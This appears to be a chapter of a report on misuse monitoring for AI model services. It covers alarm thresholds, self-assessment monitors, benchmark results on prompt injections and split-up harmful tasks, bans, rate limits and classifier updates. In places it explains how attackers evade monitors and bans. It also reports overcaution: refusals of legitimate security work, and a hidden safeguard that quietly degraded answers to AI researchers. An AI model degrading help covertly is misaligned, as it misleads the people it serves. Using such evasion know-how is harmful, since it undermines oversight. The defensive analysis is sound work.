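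Other providers handle data retention differently. OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing in August 2026 as a way to monitor the use of its frontier models without retaining prompts and outputs, as Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. For models it does not class as frontier or advanced, Google may log a customer's prompts when automated classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigation. This could work against crude probing, where the first few attempts are likely to trigger a classifier, but a distillation campaign made up of ordinary questions might never trigger logging.

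## Setting the alarm when attackers are rare

A provider that can compare many attempts still has to decide how much evidence should raise an alarm. If attackers are rare, a threshold that looks strict in a test can produce more false alarms than the provider's staff can handle.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a service has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers. A detector catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of benign accounts. It therefore flags 90 attackers and 9,999 benign accounts, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

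Most people guess a much higher share, because they overlook how few attackers there were to begin with. This mistake is the base-rate fallacy. In 2000, Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out its consequences for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. If *b* is the base rate (the share of accounts that belong to attackers), *β* the detection rate and *α* the false-positive rate per account, Bayes' theorem gives

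share of flags that are right = *bβ* / (*bβ* + (1 − *b*)*α*).

The same relation is easier to use as a ratio:

right flags ÷ wrong flags = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *β*/*α*.

Here *b*/(1 − *b*) is 1/9,999 and *β*/*α* is 90. For half the flags to be right, *β*/*α* would have to be 9,999, which requires a false-positive rate of about 0.009%.

| False-positive rate per account | Attackers flagged | Benign accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
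|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The table's figures are optimistic, because a threshold strict enough to flag fewer benign accounts usually misses more attackers too. At a false-positive rate of 1%, catching every attacker would raise the share of correct flags only from 0.89% to 0.99%.

Axelsson's example was a small office network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With a false-positive rate of 0.001% per event, two thirds of the alarms are right if the detector catches every intrusion, and 58% if it catches only 70%. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector produces about 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of alarms are right.

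Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he turned to studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most operators no longer trust an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. A provider that wants people to take every alarm seriously may therefore need a false-positive rate well below 0.009%.

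### Why rates with different units do not compare

If each of the million accounts has 20 conversations a week, with five requests in each, a false-positive rate of 0.1% creates very different amounts of work depending on whether the detector judges requests, conversations or accounts.

| Unit | Units per week | False alarms at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 100 million | 100,000 a week |
| Conversation | 20 million | 20,000 a week |
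| Account, judged weekly | 1 million | 1,000 a week |
| Whole service, judged weekly | 1 | One in about 19 years |

Brown's monitor refused 1.47% of benign conversations in one test, which would be 294,000 a week on this service. Khilar's hollowed monitor had a false alarm rate of 1.9%, but that rate applies to samples of a week's traffic, so it would mean about one false alarm a year. Each of those alarms would take much longer to investigate because it concerns a whole group of accounts.

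The number of accounts wrongly flagged depends on how the falsely flagged requests are distributed. If the 100,000 false flags fall at random, they affect about 95,000 different accounts. If they all come from security testers who each trigger 50, they affect 2,000.

The base rate also depends on whether accounts or requests are counted. If each of the 100 attackers sends 5,000 requests a week, attackers make up 0.01% of accounts but about 0.5% of requests. If a detector catches 90% of their requests and has a false-positive rate of 0.1% per request, about 82% of its flags would be correct. But if the false flags fall at random, suspending every flagged account would remove the 100 attackers and about 95,000 innocent customers.

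### Review in stages

Reading the history of all 10,089 flagged accounts in the first example, at 20 minutes each, would take about 3,400 hours. Providers reduce this work by checking in stages. They score every account with a method that takes little compute, use a stronger model to examine the accounts with high scores, and have a person read those that remain.

If the stronger model confirms 95% of the attackers it examines and 1% of the benign accounts, a person has to review about 86 attackers and 100 benign accounts, which takes about 62 hours. The 1% figure is probably too optimistic, because the benign accounts that reach the stronger model resemble attackers, so it will make more mistakes with them than with ordinary accounts. If it confirms 10% of them, the person has to review 1,000 benign accounts, and only 8% of the cases are attackers. An operator should therefore measure the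 stronger model's errors on accounts that the initial score has already flagged.

Staging also misses some attackers, because the stronger model never examines accounts that the cheap score doesn't flag. Detection in this example falls from 90% to 85.5%. An operator can compensate by making the cheap score more sensitive, as Anthropic did with its first-stage probe. The system built by Cunningham and colleagues flagged only 0.05% of traffic in its trial, but on a service with ten million daily requests that would still be 5,000 flags a day, too many for a small team to read.

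Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes a queue of human reviews that staff use to decide borderline cases and to audit the automated systems. Reviewers who see only flagged accounts cannot tell what the automated score misses, but a random sample of unflagged accounts will rarely include an attacker. In the example, ten attackers remain among 989,911 unflagged accounts, so a sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including one. Reviewers' time is better spent on accounts that scored just below the threshold.

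### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a score produced by the same model that held the conversation. After each response, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude records whether the user asked for something potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason. This takes little computation because the model has just processed the conversation and its intermediate results are still in memory. The overhead is under 2%, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

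At a false-positive rate of 1% of conversations, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had found potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, so harmful conversations that both models missed don't lower them. Claude learned self-assessment from examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and 凤凰网 notes that Claude may have inherited that model's blind spots.

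Self-assessment improves with model size. Across four sizes, the detection rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest, again with 1% false positives. Self-assessment also detects kinds of misuse missing from the training data. After Anthropic removed every example of fraud from that data, the model still caught 80–90% of fraud.

Self-assessment was weak at blocking requests immediately, reducing the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%. Immediate blocks also give attackers feedback, so Anthropic instead collects the results silently and groups them by organisation every night. It refers organisations with several high-risk flags in one day to the safety team. 凤凰网 reports that one investigation found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer.

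The nightly grouping combines judgements about individual requests into a defence that works across many requests. This is essential at a 1% false-positive rate, because the imagined service, with 20 million conversations a week, would produce 200,000 false flags weekly.

### Comparing monitors at the same false-positive rate

A fair comparison holds every monitor to the same limit on false positives. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitor configurations, allowing each to flag at most 10% of benign conversations. The test set contains about 6,200 artificial conversations between a user, an AI agent and its tools. Some of the attacks split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. Others are prompt injections, which hide a malicious instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email.

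Pramod and colleagues avoid F1, a popular score that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, because it depends on how common attacks are in the test. The detector with 90% detection and 1% false positives would have an F1 of 0.94 if half the accounts belonged to attackers, but only 0.02 if one in 10,000 did.

They also measured timing. Their "harm window" opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. These are the results for four configurations that used the same language model, Gemma 4:

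| What the monitor reads and judges | Divided tasks caught | First flag in window | Injections caught | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The whole conversation, judging its intent | 96% | 17% | Over the limit | Over the limit |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Suspicious passages that another step has extracted | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

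The monitor that judged the conversation's intent had a false positive rate of at least 63% on injections at every threshold. It had the best detection rate for divided tasks, so a provider that tested only on those would have chosen a monitor that is unusable against injections.

Most badly timed flags on divided tasks came too early, often during preparations that did no direct harm. An early flag like this is a poor reason to stop an agent, but an aggregate-level defence could keep it as weak evidence.

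The benchmark also contains conversations in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count a flag on these as a false positive because the agent does no harm. With most language models, the monitors that judged actions flagged 28–48% of these conversations. A detector of probing is meant to find refused attempts, so someone building one would count many of these flags as correct. Evaluators need to agree on what counts as a false positive before they compare rates.

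A 10% limit on false positives is useful for ranking monitors but far too lax for an alarm. In a million conversations that included 100 divided tasks, the monitor that judged actions in context would catch about 94 of the tasks and might wrongly flag nearly 100,000 conversations. The ranking could also change at stricter limits. The benchmark has only 583 benign counterparts to the divided tasks, too few to measure a false-positive rate near 0.009%.

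### Testing a detector

A useful test uses traffic like the service's own. Axelsson criticises a large American evaluation of intrusion detectors because the evaluators used simulated traffic and gave no argument that it resembled traffic elsewhere. Detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new, but false alarms did not rise. Axelsson suspects this was because the evaluators changed the attacks between training and testing but not the ordinary traffic.

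Anthropic tested a classifier for nuclear-related conversations on artificial exchanges, where it caught almost 95% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. But artificial exchanges may lack the odd requests that cause false alarms in practice. Finding no false alarms is also weaker evidence when the test is small. If a detector wrongly flags none of *n* independent benign accounts, its true false-positive rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.009% would therefore take about 33,000 benign accounts with no false flags.

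The tester should set the threshold on past data and write it down before seeing any results. When Pramod and colleagues set their thresholds on separate benign conversations instead of picking the ones that performed best on the test data, the share of divided tasks flagged inside the harm window fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

The final test should use data from a later period that nobody has used to build or tune the detector. A random split puts requests from one account, or even one campaign, in both the training and test sets, so the detector may only be recognising what it has seen before. Splitting by date also tests the detector on the kinds of changes in customers and products that will occur when it is in use. Two of Khilar's monitors looked useful at first, but not when Khilar ran them on data from later weeks.

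Testing continues after launch, because ordinary traffic changes. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compares a classifier's latest scores with a stored reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

*D* = maxₓ |*F*_recent(*x*) − *F*_reference(*x*)|,

where *F*(*x*) is the share of scores at or below *x*. If 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2, but only 70% of the latest 100 are, *D* is at least 0.25. To set the alarm, Leong ran the check on 50 streams with no change and took the 97th percentile of the highest values of *D*.

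The check detected 86.8% of simulated changes, with an average delay of about 40 requests when it compared the latest 100. But these changes were large, since most replaced benign requests with harmful ones, and a campaign that makes up a tiny share of traffic would hardly change *D*. On mixed production traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated the threshold. An attack, a new customer or a fault in the classifier could each cause a drift alarm, so someone has to investigate before changing the threshold.

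The last step is an adaptive red team, a group of testers who know how the detector works and try to avoid it. Pramod and colleagues caution that good results on their benchmark don't show how well a detector works against deliberate adversaries. The team should face the frozen threshold and the normal consequences of an alarm, including bans, which did not apply to the accounts AISI used. The results should include the share of campaigns caught and the number of attempts before the first alarm. If the team's findings lead to improvements, as happened with Brown's monitor, a different team should test the final version.

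### Signs of a badly set alarm

When attackers are rare, researchers and testers often fill the review queue. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review in which a model searched contractors' conversations for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

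The random sample was a sensible precaution, because Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job testing its models through one of its vendors. But with a sample of only 30, up to about 10% of the testing transcripts could have involved misuse even if none of the sampled ones did.

Filtering out every tester could let such a person go undetected. Self-assessment allows a narrower exemption. An administrator can state that a tester has permission to examine a particular piece of software, and Claude still flags attacks on anything else.

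When alarms rise in proportion to traffic, the operator has usually set a fixed threshold. If an organisation is reported after three flags in a day, and each benign conversation has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, an organisation with 20 benign conversations a day has about a 0.1% chance of being falsely reported. An organisation with 1,000 would expect ten false flags a day and have a 99.7% chance of being falsely reported. Its threshold would have to be about 22 flags to keep that chance near 0.1%. Comparing each customer's flags with the number expected for its volume avoids this problem, though heavy users with unusual work will still need separate limits.

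A sudden jump in false alarms suggests that something other than attackers has changed, such as the classifier or the mix of customers. If the same topic keeps producing false alarms, the cause may be a wrong verdict on one cluster. Regular alarms about benchmarking or homework point to the benign coordination that Khilar describes.

A lack of alarms can also mean that the detector has failed. Because attackers are so rare, a detector that never raised an alarm would still be right about 99.99% of the million accounts. Leong found that three reasoning models returned no valid score in 100 attempts when limited to 16 output tokens. Software that records an empty answer as a default score can hide such a failure completely. An operator should count missing scores as faults and regularly run known test cases through the whole system to check that the alarm still works.

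## Responding to a detected campaign

Once reviewers agree that an alarm is real, the provider has to decide what to do about the accounts behind it. Network operators usually block the source. One of the laboratories that supplied data to Jung and colleagues had done this automatically for years. Its staff observed that attackers generally broke into a local machine within a few hours when blocking failed, but needed days to weeks when it worked.

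The comparison comes from staff experience, not an experiment, and other things may have gone wrong on the same days. It still gives a realistic idea of what blocking achieves, which is mostly a delay. The laboratory learned about wrongly blocked visitors mainly from help desk complaints, so it probably missed those who gave up without complaining.

### What a ban costs the attacker

The cost of a ban depends mostly on how many accounts the campaign uses up. The following estimate rests on four assumptions:

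- The attacker needs *N* = 800,000 attempts, as in AISI's search against the input classifier for GPT-5.
- The service flags half of them (*f* = 0.5).
- It closes an account at the tenth flag (*k* = 10).
- It cannot link the accounts to one another.

accounts needed = *N* × *f* / *k* = 800,000 × 0.5 / 10 = 40,000.

Each account lasts for 20 attempts on average. If we assume an account costs $1, the attacker would pay $40,000. If we assume it costs $20, the total would be $800,000. AISI spent $210 on queries from accounts exempt from bans, so even the lower total is about 190 times as much.

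Bans on this scale would probably stop a lone hobbyist, but they might not stop a large company. The three companies in Anthropic's February report used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them.

A lower threshold makes the attack more expensive but also closes more honest accounts. Suppose a heavy user sends 1,000 harmless requests a month, and the safeguard wrongly flags 0.38% of them at random, the refusal rate of Anthropic's earlier classifiers. The user then collects 3.8 false flags a month on average. If the service counts flags over a month, the trade-off looks like this:

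| Flags before closure | Accounts the attacker needs | Chance that the heavy user loses the account in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 133,000 | 73% |
| 5 | 80,000 | 33% |
| 10 | 40,000 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 20,000 | Almost zero |

The last column is too optimistic for anyone whose work resembles an attack. A security tester whose requests trigger a flag half the time would lose an account after about 20 requests, as the attacker does.

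Linking accounts to each other helps, where the provider can do it. Suppose closing an account also exposes four others that have used, on average, half of their 20 attempts. The five accounts then yield 60 attempts instead of 100, so the attacker needs about 67,000 accounts.

### How providers treat repeated violations

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI may send accounts that pass a risk threshold to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for verified access, or restrict the account's biological or cyber capabilities. In more serious cases, it suspends or bans the account. Repeated attempts, such as continued requests for help chaining exploits, count as evidence. The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, an automated summary of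 an OpenAI post, also mentions banning a user's other accounts and trying to stop the user from opening new ones.

OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary for accounts it considers higher risk. Under this setting, the model refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence. A wrongly suspected user loses some help but keeps the account. The setting may also mislead a prober, because other accounts face a different boundary, but this is an untested conjecture.

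OpenAI can temporarily revoke access to its cyber models for customers who build their own applications. A customer who needs access back before a seven-day period ends can contact support. If the application gives each user a separate safety identifier, OpenAI can cut off one person after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access because of a single user. A temporary suspension disrupts an attacker less than closing the account would, because the account becomes usable again.

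Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that when classifiers flag a request, the first response on most interfaces is to have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does. For repeated violations, Anthropic relies on its nightly review of Claude's self-assessments.

There is less to go on for Google, since evidence on what happens to an account after an automated flag is lacking.

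### Slowing suspicious users

A daily limit is the simplest way to slow a campaign. At a limit of 200 requests a day, one account would need 11 years to make 800,000 attempts, but 100 accounts could finish in 40 days. A uniform limit also affects every honest heavy user. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide for security customers says the company's safeguards can block, slow or reroute a request, but it gives no figures for the effect on attackers.

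In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) tested a delay that grows as a user looks more suspicious. Before the user can read an answer, their computer has to find a piece of text whose hash (a fixed-length code) starts with *k* zeros in binary. This takes 2^*k* guesses on average, so each additional zero doubles the work. The service can check the solution with a single calculation.

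To set the puzzle's difficulty, the researchers estimated how much each answer reveals. They trained up to 250 models on the defender's data and had them vote on each query. An answer reveals more when the models disagree. The service adds up these estimates for each user, compares the total with the total expected of an ordinary user after the same number of queries, and makes the puzzle harder as the gap grows. It needs to store only one number per user.

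The table gives results for a classifier of small photographs. Times include the querying, and the last column shows the accuracy of a copy trained on the classifier's answers.

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| Attacker with realistic images | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |
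| Attacker with images from another collection | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
| Attacker with artificial images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

Puzzles delayed the attacker who made the best copy by only 31 seconds, about the same as an honest user. Distillers who send real customers' questions resemble this attacker, so puzzles would probably do little against them. Puzzles work best against unusual queries, which a detector may be able to find anyway.

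Dziedzic and colleagues argue that opening more accounts would not help an attacker if the service set the difficulty of its puzzles separately for each query, but they left testing this to future work. They also acknowledge that people with faster computers solve the puzzles sooner. For language models, the method would need a way to measure what an answer reveals with less computation, because training hundreds of voting models would be impractical.

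### Returning less information

Restricting an interface can eliminate a method of attack. Carlini and colleagues extracted models' final layers with an attack that depended on two interface features. The service reported the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and it let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, up to 300 at once in OpenAI's case. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

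Hiding probabilities and blocking score adjustments hurts some honest developers, who use the probabilities to judge how confident a model is and the adjustments to control its output. Hiding only the probabilities may not be enough, as Chen and Gong's attack showed. Neither restriction hinders distillation, which needs only ordinary answers.

For a refusal classifier, returning less information mostly means withholding scores and explanations. Attackers did worse without these details in experiments by Kaneko and Baldwin and in *FORK*, but withholding them also leaves honest users to guess why the service blocked them.

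Anthropic went further in June 2026 and hid a safeguard completely. Claude Fable 5 was meant to give less effective help, without telling the user, when it detected requests aimed at developing advanced language models. Willison (2026), citing the original system card, reported that these included work on training pipelines and specialised chips. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes an immediate outcry among AI researchers.

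Within two days, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go openly to an older model, and developers would receive a reason. In a statement that Willison quotes, the company explained that "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", whereas it could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner. It called its choice to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff".

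The episode shows that hidden safeguards can harm ordinary researchers, who may trust a poor answer and waste days on it, whereas a determined competitor can check suspicious answers against other sources. It does not measure how well these safeguards resist probing.

### Delaying bans and adding randomness

Delaying a ban, as Chen and colleagues proposed, hides from the adversary which attempt led to detection, and a nightly review has a similar effect. But the adversary can keep making attempts during the delay. If the provider waits a week, a campaign that makes 22,000 attempts a day can make another 154,000, almost a fifth of an 800,000-attempt search.

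The provider can keep blocking individual requests while it postpones the ban. The attacker still learns whether each attempt was blocked, so the delay hides only how the aggregate-level defence works. There seems to be no published test of delayed bans on a language model service. Warnings are fair to an honest user who has made a mistake, but they also alert a prober that the account has attracted attention.

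Ali and colleagues found randomness modestly useful for image classifiers. The possible gain for a refusal classifier can only be calculated, for want of a similar test. If the safeguard randomly reverses its decision with probability *e*, one answer can carry at most

1 − *H*(*e*) bits,

where *H* is the formula from the first section. At *e* = 10%, the limit is 0.53 bits, so a search would need about 1.9 times as many attempts if its length is inversely proportional to the information per answer. But the service would also block one in ten harmless requests and allow one in ten harmful ones, which is far too high a price.

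The operator could randomly block some requests that score just below the threshold and decide all others as usual. If 0.5% of harmless requests fall in that range and the service blocks a tenth of them, the share of harmless requests blocked by mistake rises by 0.05 percentage points. The service should make the same decision each time someone repeats a request word for word. Otherwise repetition would reveal which blocks were random, and an honest user would get inconsistent answers to the same question.

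### Updating the classifier

Banning accounts doesn't fix the weakness their operators were looking for. Updating the safeguards can fix it for everyone, and may also make what the adversary has learned about what the old safeguards blocked useless.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how few examples an update needs. They took six known jailbreak strategies and gave the defender one successful example of each. The best of their five methods works as follows:

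1. A language model writes about 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests.
2. The defender trains an input classifier on the imitations, together with harmless requests.
3. The defender adjusts the threshold to keep the refusal rate close to its old level.

Across three models, attack success fell by an average of 99.6% for the strategies in the examples and by 93.6% for variants the defender had not seen. A method that wrote text-matching rules also worked well on the original strategies but much worse on the variants. Generating more imitations greatly improved the results, while using a better model to write them helped modestly.

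Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. This may make the method look better than it is, because the training data and the test both drew harmless requests from WildChat. Peng and colleagues also assume that the provider can recognise a successful attack afterwards. A detector that records only blocked attempts does not supply examples of successful ones. In the *Harbour* log, the most useful entry for an update would be a tenth question that got through.

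Later evidence comes mostly from the companies themselves. When OpenAI tested Astra against known jailbreaks, half the attack prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to create training data. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts and 97.3% of those in a high-risk biology category, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% and 5.8%. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat earlier models.

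Anthropic had to update Fable 5's safeguards after Amazon researchers found a way past them and the US government restricted the model. Before restoring access, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use that method, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). The figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks new methods.

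Strict classifiers also need correcting when they block harmless questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, mainly by blocking fewer everyday questions about subjects such as symptoms and laboratory results.

Automatically retraining a classifier on whatever a suspected attacker sends creates another risk, because the attacker can fill a campaign with harmless questions and train the classifier to block them. Someone should review the examples before training and test the new classifier on ordinary traffic before release.

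### Requiring verified identity

Identity checks could change the account estimate more than any ban threshold, because 40,000 verified identities are much harder to obtain than 40,000 email addresses. Attackers can still use stolen or borrowed identities, and OpenAI includes compromised trusted users among the threats it plans for. There is no public evidence on how many attackers these checks stop.

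Providers mostly use verification to relax safeguards for security professionals, not as a condition of ordinary use. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
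| Specialized Access | Organisations only | 25 | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing company without recognised credentials needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain their data, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

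OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals have to pass a government ID check and sign in with a physical security key. In OpenAI's tests, the Daybreak Blue tier raised the share of exploit demonstrations that Astra completed from 2.4% to 92%. Security teams use such demonstrations to decide which flaws to repair first, so the ordinary safeguards block much defensive work. According to the troubleshooting guide, Blue members who use Astra still face standard safeguards for now and have to choose a smaller model to get fewer refusals.

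Many defenders find the burden too heavy. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes researchers who had to restart whole sessions because Claude rejected even harmless follow-up messages once it had objected to something. In the OpenAI forum thread *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a customer paying £90 a month reports being flagged for auditing their own code. The customer had failed verification without learning why, and was afraid to ask more security questions in case OpenAI closed the account. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision. The company has also admitted that its own technical error removed some individuals' Daybreak Blue access, and it asked them to apply again.

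These are individual complaints, which cannot show how common the problem is. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes a smoother experience, with Anthropic's approval coming within days. Helton criticized the remaining restriction on writing ransomware because it seemed more like a suggestion than a firm control. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and presents verified access as the remedy.

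### Channels for outside testers

People who test the safeguards need somewhere to report what they find. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no reporting channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

A reporting channel does not always make testing safe for researchers. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that probing for harmful answers breaks the companies' usage rules, and that legal protections for security research may not cover it. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, but participants must first be accepted and sign agreements not to publish without consent. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is open to anyone and requires no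 such agreement. Testers may also warn other affected companies, and Anthropic does not pay them for taking part.

Google says jailbreaks take long-term work to fix, so it excludes them from its vulnerability programme and relies on reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks, as Peng and colleagues found. They also note that the buttons give users no room to describe a method. Both have a stake in this. Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply after reporting a serious jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI.

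Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have also supported paid reporting programmes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. If testers in such a programme register their accounts and dates in advance, reviewers can check whether an alarm is a known exercise. The testers' successful attempts also provide the examples needed to update the detector.
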